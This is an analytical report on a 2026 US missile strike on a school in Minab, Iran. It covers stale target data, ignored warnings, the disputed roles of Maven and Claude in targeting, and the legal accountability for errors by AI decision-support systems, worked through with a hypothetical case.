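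The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible. President Trump suggested that Iran might have done it, and in June he said "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

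Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while other Iranian statements put the total at 175 or more. On 9 April Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab County, lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, who had their classes on the ground floor, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school. Airwars counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. These two lower totals are the most reliable, because they are based on identified victims and an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to understate the harm from an American strike.

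### How a school stayed on the target list

The building used to be part of the naval base, so its original listing as a military site was presumably correct. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that Iran fenced the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016, opened three public entrances, and painted the walls blue and pink. Bloomberg published an investigation in September, based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline overstates the findings, which name reliance on AI as one of three failures. By that account, the walls and separate entrances appear to have been complete by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings.

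In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarised. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database.

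Old imagery does not fully explain the failure. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. A clear picture from that year should have shown the playground. The image may have been poor, or reviewers may have checked only that the building was still there and trusted the label for what it was used for. The second explanation would resemble the confirmation bias that investigators found in the Kabul strike.

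In March the Post's sources disagreed about what the target was. One said that analysts had identified the building as a factory and that it was an approved target. Another said there was an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building. Later reporting mostly supports a third version, in which the building was still listed as part of the naval base. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better aim would have saved the children if the target was the depot but not if it was the school itself.

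### An old database and its late replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. If an analyst studying Iran's coastal defences notices a new playground at a building listed as a naval facility, MIDB and every target list planners draw from it will still describe the building as a naval facility unless someone updates its entry.

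Each entry has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry. The same person thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working there. The United States had also neglected this work for years. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

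The DIA plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS (Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System), but the change is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about them, a DIA spokesperson referred generally to the thorough work of the assigned analysts.

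Some targeting experts want software to compare the database with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. This looks like a good use of automation, because a false alarm wastes only a little of an analyst's time. Suppose the database has 10,000 entries, of which 100 have become civilian buildings. If the software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, analysts have 585 entries to check. At half an hour each, that is about 37 working days for one person. Most of the flags would be mistaken, as most of SKYNET's probably were, but SKYNET's mistakes put innocent people under suspicion.

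Vetting by other intelligence agencies might also have caught the error, but it is optional. Commanders are meant to ask for it mainly when they see a high risk of error or possible civilian use, and an outdated entry can hide both. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether it asked other agencies to vet them.

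### Stale-data warnings and 1,000 targets in a day

Three sources told CNN in July that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind proposed targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to the news site Common Dreams. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

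The reported warnings were that the intelligence was old, not that anyone had found a school. A commander who sees the same warning on hundreds of targets learns little about any one of them, and most old entries for missile sites and barracks may still be right. But the warnings did show which entries needed rechecking, and comparing one building with a current satellite image is not difficult.

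The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, leaving staff far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, though nobody has said publicly whether the school was one of them.

Time pressure is a weak excuse in this case. The school was hit within about two hours of the first bombs, so it was almost certainly a deliberate target chosen in advance. The United States and Israel also decided when the war would start. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or ten hours for a team of 50. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike. A surprise attack may lose its value if delayed, but a commander short of time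 could have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list.

### The cuts to civilian harm staff

After its 2022 action plan, the Pentagon set up civilian harm teams whose job included finding schools near military sites. By the time of the strike, Hegseth's department had dismantled most of them. ProPublica reported that about 90 per cent of the mission was gone and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although the command later refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required the Pentagon to maintain, went from more than 30 staff to seven, according to an October letter from House members that Rep. Crow's office (2026) published.

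Bloomberg reported that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. This does not prove that the cuts caused the strike, and NPR (2026) explicitly declined to draw that conclusion. Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets closely in a few days. They could have compared the target list with a list of schools, but someone would still have had to heed their warning. Officers had overruled a correct warning about children before the 2016 strike in Mosul, and commanders willing to bypass warnings about old data might have overruled a civilian harm adviser too.

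### Did Maven or Claude contribute?

People suspected AI almost immediately because the campaign relied on Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven had picked the school, since American planners had been compiling Iranian targets for decades and the site was probably already on a list.

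The first detailed accounts blamed people. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said that analysts had missed both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti added that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search could have prevented the disaster. That is plausible for software asked to check the entry against new evidence, but software that takes the entry as its starting point will repeat the error.

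In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for software. Officials said that Maven had cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that some Central Command staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it did not do. If so, staff may have taken the lack of an alert as evidence that a person or the software had checked the intelligence. This would be a less familiar form of automation bias than the one reported with Lavender, where officers accepted the names the system recommended.

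Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one. Whether the staff's expectation was reasonable depends on what the company and the Pentagon had told them Maven could do, which neither has published.

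Bloomberg's account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. In one, the software failed to flag old data, and in the other, commanders bypassed warnings. Both could be right if the warnings appeared in a different program, or if the software showed how old an entry was but did not detect that newer evidence contradicted it. A former senior defence official quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that agencies build target databases on Maven itself, which makes the first explanation less likely. The system's logs could probably show what happened. Most of the blame lies with the command if an officer dismissed a warning, but the software's design and the staff's training deserve more of it if no warning appeared.

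Reports about Claude, the Anthropic language model the military used within Maven, conflict even more. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti described a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents, and said that language models were a long way from making targeting decisions. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

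Some of this disagreement may come from the word "suggest". Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, wrote that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. If an officer asked for IRGC naval facilities in southern Iran, a model could return the Minab building because the database listed it as one. The model would then have "suggested" the school by doing what the officer asked. Nobody has shown that this happened. On the public evidence, people created the false label long before Claude existed. It is still unclear whether the software made the label look more trustworthy than it was.

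### An investigation without a public report

After an important strike, American analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish, among other things, whether the weapon hit the intended target. For the Minab strike, analysts finished these two stages within a week and found that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab.

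A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed someone independent of every agency involved in the strike. This is somewhat reasonable, since the DIA supplied the wrong label and would have been examining its own work. But Cohen's other sources said that both reviews could have run at the same time, and that leaders feared another embarrassing DIA report. In 2025 the agency had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and its director later lost his job. The sources are anonymous, so the motive remains an allegation.

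The investigating general submitted findings to Central Command in April. Sources said the command then "locked down" the material, including interviews that might have helped commanders who were still striking Iran, so that only a handful of officers could read it. This secrecy is a serious problem because officials can correct a mistake without telling the public, but they have to tell the officers who might repeat it. The official who defended the delay said the failures went back years and needed further study.

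In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. In June senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its findings (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July more than two dozen senators demanded an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a repeat. Trump said that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report, although one of CNN's sources said officials had known within days how the mistake happened.

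The House members wrote again on 8 October. In March, more than 120 of their colleagues had asked about the strike, and the department had replied only that it would share the results once the investigation was complete. A week after the October letter, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). As of early December, the report is not known to have been released. After the Kabul strike, by comparison, the military admitted its mistake within three weeks.

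The United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights and several UN special rapporteurs have called for an independent investigation. Erfan also reported a UN finding that the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. Some independent lawyers have reached weaker conclusions.

### Was the failure to verify unlawful?

The school was a civilian building, and being next to a base, or even inside one, did not make it a lawful target. The legal dispute is over whether the attackers did enough to verify the target, as the duty to take feasible precautions requires. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued soon after the strike that relying on outdated intelligence pointed to a breach of that duty.

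Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out the most detailed version of this argument. It treats an attack on a civilian object as a violation on its face, but notes that the United States excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes. Failing to verify the target would be a separate violation. The analysis found it difficult to reconcile the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target with a strike on a fixed building whose conversion was visible in unclassified images. This is persuasive because the usual reasons for accepting uncertainty, such as a moving target or an enemy about to fire, were absent. But a military lawyer who reviewed the file might not have found the error, because the lawyer would have been reading the same outdated label.

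If it had become clear after an early missile strike that the building was a school, the attackers might also have had a duty to stop. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts. A teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute after the first, which would have left almost no time for a reassessment.

A war crime is much harder to prove. Just Security concluded that the strike fell well short of intentionally attacking civilian objects, a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, because nobody who chose the target appeared to know that it was a school. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), agreed that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argued that a gross failure to verify can be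 evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo considered this failure so obvious that it would be hard to deny at least a conscious acceptance of the risk.

Bo's argument seemed too strong in March, when the public evidence suggested that officers had believed an old label. CNN's July report makes it more plausible. An officer who orders a strike knowing that the data are years old has accepted some risk of hitting civilians, but that is different from knowing that children are in the building. It therefore matters how the warnings were worded and whether the officers who bypassed them also approved this target. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to proceed "inexcusable". That is a fair judgment of the conduct if CNN's sources are right, but it does not establish what the officers intended.

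Bo also considered what would follow if planners had used Maven. Such platforms let users choose datasets and can flag how recent the data are, so failing to set up the platform properly could itself breach the duty of precaution. On this view, if Palantir was not responsible for the data, as it said, the military would have had a duty to check them.

The more realistic charge, according to Just Security, is dereliction of duty under American military law. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and at least negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The law covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst at the DIA could not be charged under it. The public does not yet know whether the DIA or Central Command was responsible for keeping the school's entry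 up to date.

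## Who is legally responsible for a wrong recommendation

Suppose an army fighting an insurgent group uses a program to nominate suspected members as targets. An official at headquarters wrote the secret criteria for membership, and engineers at a private company built the program, which applies them to phone records. The program gives a generator repairman a score of 0.9 because he travels constantly and often calls three known fighters. An analyst forwards his name, and a commander who has never seen the criteria approves a strike that kills him. He was a civilian who had been calling the fighters about their generators.

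When a man is wrongly nominated as a target, who is at fault depends on how his name got onto the list. The official who set the criteria may have been wrong to count anyone in regular contact with three fighters as a member. If the criteria were sound, the program may have attributed to him the calls of a fighter who used to own his phone. Or the analyst may have had the man's repair invoices on file and never opened them. As long as the criteria and the file are secret, his family cannot find out which of these happened.

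### The state's responsibility

State responsibility does not depend on the family knowing who made the mistake. Under rules the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. West (2024) explains in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that whatever a state's armed forces do in a conflict is attributable to it, even if soldiers exceed their authority or ignore instructions. The engineers' work is also attributable to the state if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, according to Sari and Evans (2026) in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*.

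The family must still show a breach, and the death of a civilian does not prove one. Sari and Evans argue that a commander who did everything feasible to verify a target has met the duty to verify it, even if civilians unexpectedly die. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake also excuses the attack, as the United States maintains. West argues that a state that wants the benefits of autonomous weapons must accept responsibility when their errors lead to indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks. This reasoning fits the repairman's case fairly well, since the army knew its program would sometimes be wrong. But the rules on state responsibility can't settle whether a mistake excuses the attack, because they only govern what follows when a state breaks an obligation set by other rules.

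A state in breach must stop the unlawful conduct, guarantee where appropriate that it will not happen again, and make full reparation. Here it would have to compensate the family and probably also withdraw any criteria that would flag other repairmen. Commanders must also investigate alleged violations by their troops and punish those responsible, and West notes that failing to do so is itself a violation. But this duty does little for the family if the army has recorded the repairman as a dead fighter.

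The main weakness of state responsibility is that it is hard to enforce. The victim's own government would normally have to bring the claim, and it may be an ally of the state responsible for the death. The International Court of Justice can hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Courts in the victim's country usually could not hear a claim against the other state, because states have immunity for their military acts.

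### Intent, mistake and recklessness

Criminal responsibility is personal, and for war crimes it depends heavily on what the accused intended and knew. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. To be convicted under the statute, a person must generally have acted with intent and knowledge. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events.

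The commander meant to kill the repairman, but she believed he was a fighter. This is a mistake of fact, which excuses her if it means that she lacked the required intent or knowledge. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) treats the issue as whether her reliance on faulty intelligence was a reasonable mistake. Under the Statute's wording, though, an honest belief can rule out intent even if it was careless. The more absurd the mistake, the less likely judges are to believe her. A careless belief can still put the state in breach of its duty to verify targets, or expose the commander to a lesser charge such as dereliction of duty.

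Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, is enough for criminal liability. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, in the case of Stanislav Galić, the general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. Judges at the International Criminal Court have mostly read the Rome Statute as requiring more. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites a 2008 ruling of that court for the view that such crimes require direct intent. ("AWS" stands for autonomous weapons systems.) Bo expects the law to move towards asking what risks the accused knew of or could foresee, because people who supervise machines will more often fail to stop an attack than set out to commit a crime.

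The dispute matters most when one person approves many names. Suppose the commander knows that one in ten names on the list is wrong, and she approves 100 names. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 men are fighters is about one in 38,000. She can truthfully say of each man that she thought he was a fighter, yet she is practically certain she has ordered the deaths of some civilians. A court that accepted recklessness as enough might convict her if a feasible check would have identified the civilians. A court that required intent would probably acquit, since she did not target anyone she believed was a civilian, and every army knows that some of its strikes will go wrong. Acquittal fits the Statute's wording better, but it would treat a commander who knew the error rate no more harshly than one who never asked about it.

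### The official, the engineer and the analyst

The official who wrote the criteria could be in more legal danger than the commander. If he knew that his rule covered people who only repaired equipment, but thought the army could lawfully kill them, he made a mistake of law, which is an excuse much less often than a mistake of fact. The best evidence against him would be the criteria themselves, which are classified.

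The engineers would usually be the hardest to prosecute. Sari and Evans point out that private companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, and that very few rules of the law of war concern design. In Britain, it is a crime for anyone, including a supplier's staff, to aid or abet a grave breach of the Conventions, but the listed offences concern how people use a system in war. An engineer who carelessly trained the program two years earlier, not knowing that anyone would use it to commit a crime, has probably broken none of these rules. The case against him would be much stronger if he learned that the program was mixing up phone owners and kept quiet while the army went on using it.

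A legal review before the program entered service might have caught the problem, but the law may not require one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Scharf and Bazzy say tools such as Lavender need this review, but note that Israel is not a party to the protocol. Discussing the duty of precaution, Sari and Evans argue that software that only informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. That would seem to put it outside Article 36 as well. They think it might become a method if the army attacked whatever it nominated without a further decision. On this reading, the software's legal status depends largely on the human approval, even if that approval takes only 20 seconds. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the assumption that these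 systems are harmless because they merely assist people.

The analyst had less power than anyone else in the chain and may be the easiest to blame. Bo compares this with aviation, where investigators still focused on the pilot when something went wrong, even as automation took over more and more of the flying. The analyst was wrong not to open the file, but if the army gave him 20 seconds for each name, it made that error almost inevitable, and the officer who set the pace deserves more of the blame.

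A strike can also end with none of these people being blamed, as the Kabul strike did. In a passage that Bo quotes, Azmat Khan and the law professor Oona Hathaway describe how the person who prepares a target can feel that the commander pushed for an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander can believe that the information was good and the estimate was within the limits.

### Command responsibility

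A superior can also be guilty of a crime that he neither ordered nor took part in. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a prosecutor must prove that the superior had effective control over the troops who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or punish them. The Rome Statute words the knowledge requirement more strictly for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known".

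Suppose a general commands the officer who approved the strike. He controls her and can change how her unit works. But command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and if she made an honest mistake, there may not be one. The dispute over whether recklessness is enough for a crime therefore affects the general too. If it is, and the unit keeps approving names after learning that the program flags repairmen, those later approvals could be crimes for which he is responsible. If direct intent is required, he may not be liable even though he knew everything the unit knew.

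Secrecy also affects what a commander had reason to know. After the Minab strike, Central Command reportedly restricted the investigation's findings to a handful of officers. An officer who was not allowed to read such findings has a fair defence if he repeats the mistake, but the officer who restricted them has a much weaker one. Scharf and Bazzy stress that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and may not simply trust their subordinates' assurances.

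### Relying on criteria one cannot see

Sari and Evans work through a similar case from a set of AI ethics teaching cards that a British government laboratory helped develop. A commander follows a system's recommendation and orders an urgent strike, but the system has used flawed data or analysis about civilian movements, and the strike causes excessive harm.

In their analysis, the commander had two lawful ways to use the recommendation. She could rely on the system if its designers had made it capable of meeting the legal standard for verifying targets and she had good grounds to believe it met that standard, though she still had to consider other information reasonably available to her. Otherwise, she or her staff had to check the recommendation themselves. Relying on it without either safeguard would be "no better than flipping a coin", and the attack might be indiscriminate.

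A commander does not have to test the system personally. Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on the expertise of others, so she can reasonably use a program whose code and training data she has never seen. But she does need to know its criteria for membership, because she has to decide whether a particular man is a fighter. A doctor can trust a blood test without understanding its chemistry, but not if the laboratory refuses to say which disease it detects. If a score of 0.9 actually means that the man often calls fighters, the commander needs to know that before she can weigh the score against his trade.

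Headquarters could keep the exact cut-offs secret and still tell her what the score measures, how old the data are and how often the program is wrong about people who travel for work. Without that information, her reliance on the score seems reasonable only if the other evidence would justify the strike by itself. Sari and Evans expect more certainty from a headquarters that chooses the time and place of an attack than from a patrol returning fire in an ambush, and headquarters chose when and where to strike the repairman.

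An army can meet this standard on paper even if nobody has compared the criteria with the law. The commander relies on a certificate from the testers, who relied on the official's word that the criteria were lawful. Manual checking avoids this problem, but Sari and Evans concede that it slows targeting to human speed and calls into question the point of having the system.

Official guidance may not help a commander much. In the British Ministry of Defence's main instructions on AI, Sari and Evans counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the section that covers both. Human Rights Watch warns that the standard of civilian protection can gradually fall as states accept less human judgment. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do, so if most armies come to accept a quick glance at a score, a commander's lawyers will be able to call that reasonable.

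### Following a secret legal opinion

The commander may also have heard that government lawyers approved the whole campaign in a classified opinion. Their approval cannot make an unlawful strike lawful, and it doesn't bind an international court or a foreign prosecutor. But it can help her defend herself, because it is good evidence that she did not know her orders were unlawful. The Rome Statute excuses a person who commits a war crime under orders if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. American military law has a similar defence, which fails if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful.

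In 2005, Congress gave American interrogators a defence in which good-faith reliance on legal advice is an important factor. That statute covers detention and interrogation, not air strikes. For strikes, American officers who rely on legal advice have a more practical protection, because the Justice Department both writes legal opinions and decides whether to bring federal charges. It is unlikely to prosecute an officer for following its own advice, at least under the same administration.

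A legal opinion protects only conduct that falls within its terms, and secrecy makes those terms hard to follow. Suppose the lawyers approved attacks on people who carry weapons for the group, but the commander heard only that they had approved attacks on "members". She might honestly but wrongly think that the opinion covers the unarmed repairman. She could still cite the order she received, but not advice that nobody had accurately passed on to her. The same problem could arise in the boat strikes if commanders are working from summaries of the Justice Department's memo. Law Commentary's *Families of Trinidadian Men Killed in U.S. Boat Strike* reported that no court had reviewed the memo's legal reasoning.

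American judges used to be much harder on officers who followed unlawful orders. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a military contractor, Justice Clarence Thomas recalled Captain Little, who had seized a Danish ship during an undeclared naval war with France. Little was following orders from the Secretary of the Navy that went beyond what Congress had authorised. In 1804 the Court made him pay damages to the ship's owner, although it accepted that he had acted with "pure intention". He would probably not have to pay today, because since 1988 a federal statute has made the government the defendant in most suits over what its employees do in their jobs, and the government has defences that he lacked.

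### Suing the United States

If the army in the example were American, the repairman's family would have very little chance of winning damages from the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act generally allows people to sue the government for wrongs by its employees, but it has exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* discusses two of them, which cover policy choices and the military's combatant activities in wartime. Another covers any claim that arises in a foreign country. A judge could dismiss the family's case on that ground alone, without considering whether anyone was negligent or needing to see secret evidence.

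Maritime law gives some families a better chance. On 14 October 2025 an American strike killed Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo on a boat from Venezuela to Trinidad. OPB's *Families of killed men file first U.S. federal lawsuit* (2026) reported that, according to their relatives, the two were fishermen who had been doing farm work in Venezuela and had no ties to the drug trade. Joseph's mother, Lenore Burnley, and Samaroo's sister, Sallycar Korasingh, sued in federal court in Boston in January 2026.

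The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) relies on the Death on the High Seas Act of 1920 and general maritime law. The Act covers deaths from a "wrongful act, neglect, or default" more than three nautical miles from the American shore. Neglect is much easier to prove than a war crime, because the families would not have to show that anyone meant to kill a civilian.

In June 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the families had filed in the wrong court and lacked standing, but did not address whether the killings were lawful, The Center Square reported. Even if the families overcome those objections, they may still face some of the tort act's exceptions, which courts have read into maritime claims. A victory would not help the families of people killed on land, such as the repairman.

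### Suing the company

The family might have a better chance suing the company that built the software. The Supreme Court decided Hencely by six votes to three on 22 April 2026. The case arose from a Taliban suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. An Army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible because its poor supervision allowed him to build the bomb inside the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

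Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's suit on the theory that federal law blocks nearly all such claims against a contractor working under military command in combat. The Supreme Court rejected that theory and held that the suit could go ahead because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained about.

Contractors have a defence when they follow the government's instructions. In a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the US Supreme Court set three conditions for applying this defence to design defects in military equipment. The government must have approved precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of the dangers. The Court contrasted this with a government order for air conditioners that specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety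 feature, because it could have included one and still met the contract.

The repairman's family would therefore need to know what the army ordered:

| What happened | Likely position of the company |
|---|---|
| The army required the program to count three fighters among a man's contacts as membership, and the company warned of the danger | Protected, because it built what the army specified |
| The army asked for a ranked list of names and said nothing about phones that change hands | Open to a claim that it should have added a check |
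| The company promised to flag phones that change hands, but the feature did not work | Most exposed, because it broke its own contract |

In every row, the company could also argue that the commander, not the software, decided to fire. The Court suggested that federal law might still block a suit if the challenged conduct was the military's own decision. A hurried approval could then protect the company as well as the army. The family would reply that they are suing over the design of the program, an argument that seems strongest where the company broke its contract. In 1988 an American cruiser mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking warplane and shot it down, killing 290 people. In a somewhat similar case, relatives sued both the government and companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the combat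 exception defeated both claims. Hencely weakens that precedent's protection for companies but does not clearly overrule it.

Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that Fluor would blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders about wartime policy. His concern is stronger in a targeting case than in a dispute over who should have escorted an employee around a base. The specifications and criteria would be the main evidence for both sides, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep them out. The family might then lose because they could not prove what the company had promised.

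### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some scholars think existing law is largely adequate. In a 2023 article to which Bo responds, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that soldiers who kill civilians by mistake generally commit no crime, so mistakes by autonomous weapons are a special problem only if they leave a larger accountability gap than human mistakes do. West similarly calls worries about an AI accountability gap overblown. On this view, investigators should ask whether the commander understood the system reasonably well, used it as intended and within the law, and acted properly when something went wrong. If she did, they can ask whether the people who built, tested or operated it were at fault. If nobody was, the state may still be responsible.

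This works quite well for the repairman as long as the facts are known, because for each possible cause of his death there is someone whose conduct a court could judge. But West's argument depends on an honest investigation, and the record gives little reason to expect one. None of the 1,311 Pentagon assessments that The New York Times obtained recorded a finding of wrongdoing. According to Bo, no one had prosecuted a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting by May 2025. Scharf and Bazzy add that experts may be unable to reconstruct what the software did if it has changed since a strike. Heller's comparison also needs a reliable rate of human error, and Bo points out that there isn't one.

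Scharf and Bazzy believe decision-support systems are opening an "accountability chasm" and want judges to adapt existing doctrines to close it. They would treat the software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure it was properly trained, monitor it, and intervene when it went wrong. They would be liable for violations they should have known about. Officials who buy the software and engineers who build it could also count as commanders.

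They would also treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict the people who knowingly contributed to its unlawful results as accessories. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 as an accessory to crimes committed during an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped supply the weapons.

The idea of a digital subordinate is more useful for describing what a careful commander should do than for securing a conviction. Command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software has no intent or knowledge. An engineer also lacks a general's control over an army unit, since he can neither order it to stop nor punish its members. The comparison with Katanga has a similar flaw. The court convicted him under a provision that requires helping a group that intends to commit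 crimes, but the army that killed the repairman was trying to kill a fighter. Scharf and Bazzy's approach would work better against officials who knew that their criteria covered civilians, but a prosecutor would hardly need the idea of a digital co-perpetrator in that case.

Other scholars would go further and impose criminal liability without proof of a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy reject this strict liability, mainly because the most serious international crimes have always required moral fault. They also doubt that states would agree to the new treaty it would need. Their first objection is convincing, since a war crimes conviction would mean much less if a court could impose it on an analyst who had done nothing wrong.

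Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, wrote in a line that Bo quotes that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap". In 2022 Crootof proposed a "war torts" system, under which states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful. The repairman's family would not have to prove that the commander was careless, that the program was defective or that the criteria were illegal. Of the proposals, only this one would help them if everyone had behaved reasonably.

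A family that received only money would still not know why their relative died, and a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war. Secret criteria cause a more basic problem, because the family would still have to establish that he was a civilian. If the army's rule counts anyone in regular contact with three fighters as a member of the armed group, the army can reply that it killed a member and owes nothing. Automatic compensation could even make this worse, since the army would pay fewer families if it classified more of the dead as fighters.

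## Ways to review targeting that stays classified

In the example of the generator repairman, the family could not prove he was a civilian because the army kept the criteria and his file secret. A reviewer with a security clearance could read both and tell the family whether the army had made a mistake, without publishing either. Governments already allow this kind of review in other fields, such as deportation and financial sanctions. Its value for targeting depends on what reviewers can see, what they can order the army to do, and whether they can handle thousands of nominations.

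### Legal review before a system enters service

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. The reviewers are usually government lawyers, who can read design documents and test results and advise the ministry to reject the weapon or restrict its use. The state does not have to publish their conclusions or let an outsider check them.

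Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers decision-support systems. Sari and Evans's reading would probably exclude software that only informs a commander's decision. A state can still review such software voluntarily, but its lawyers would need reliable test results. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it.

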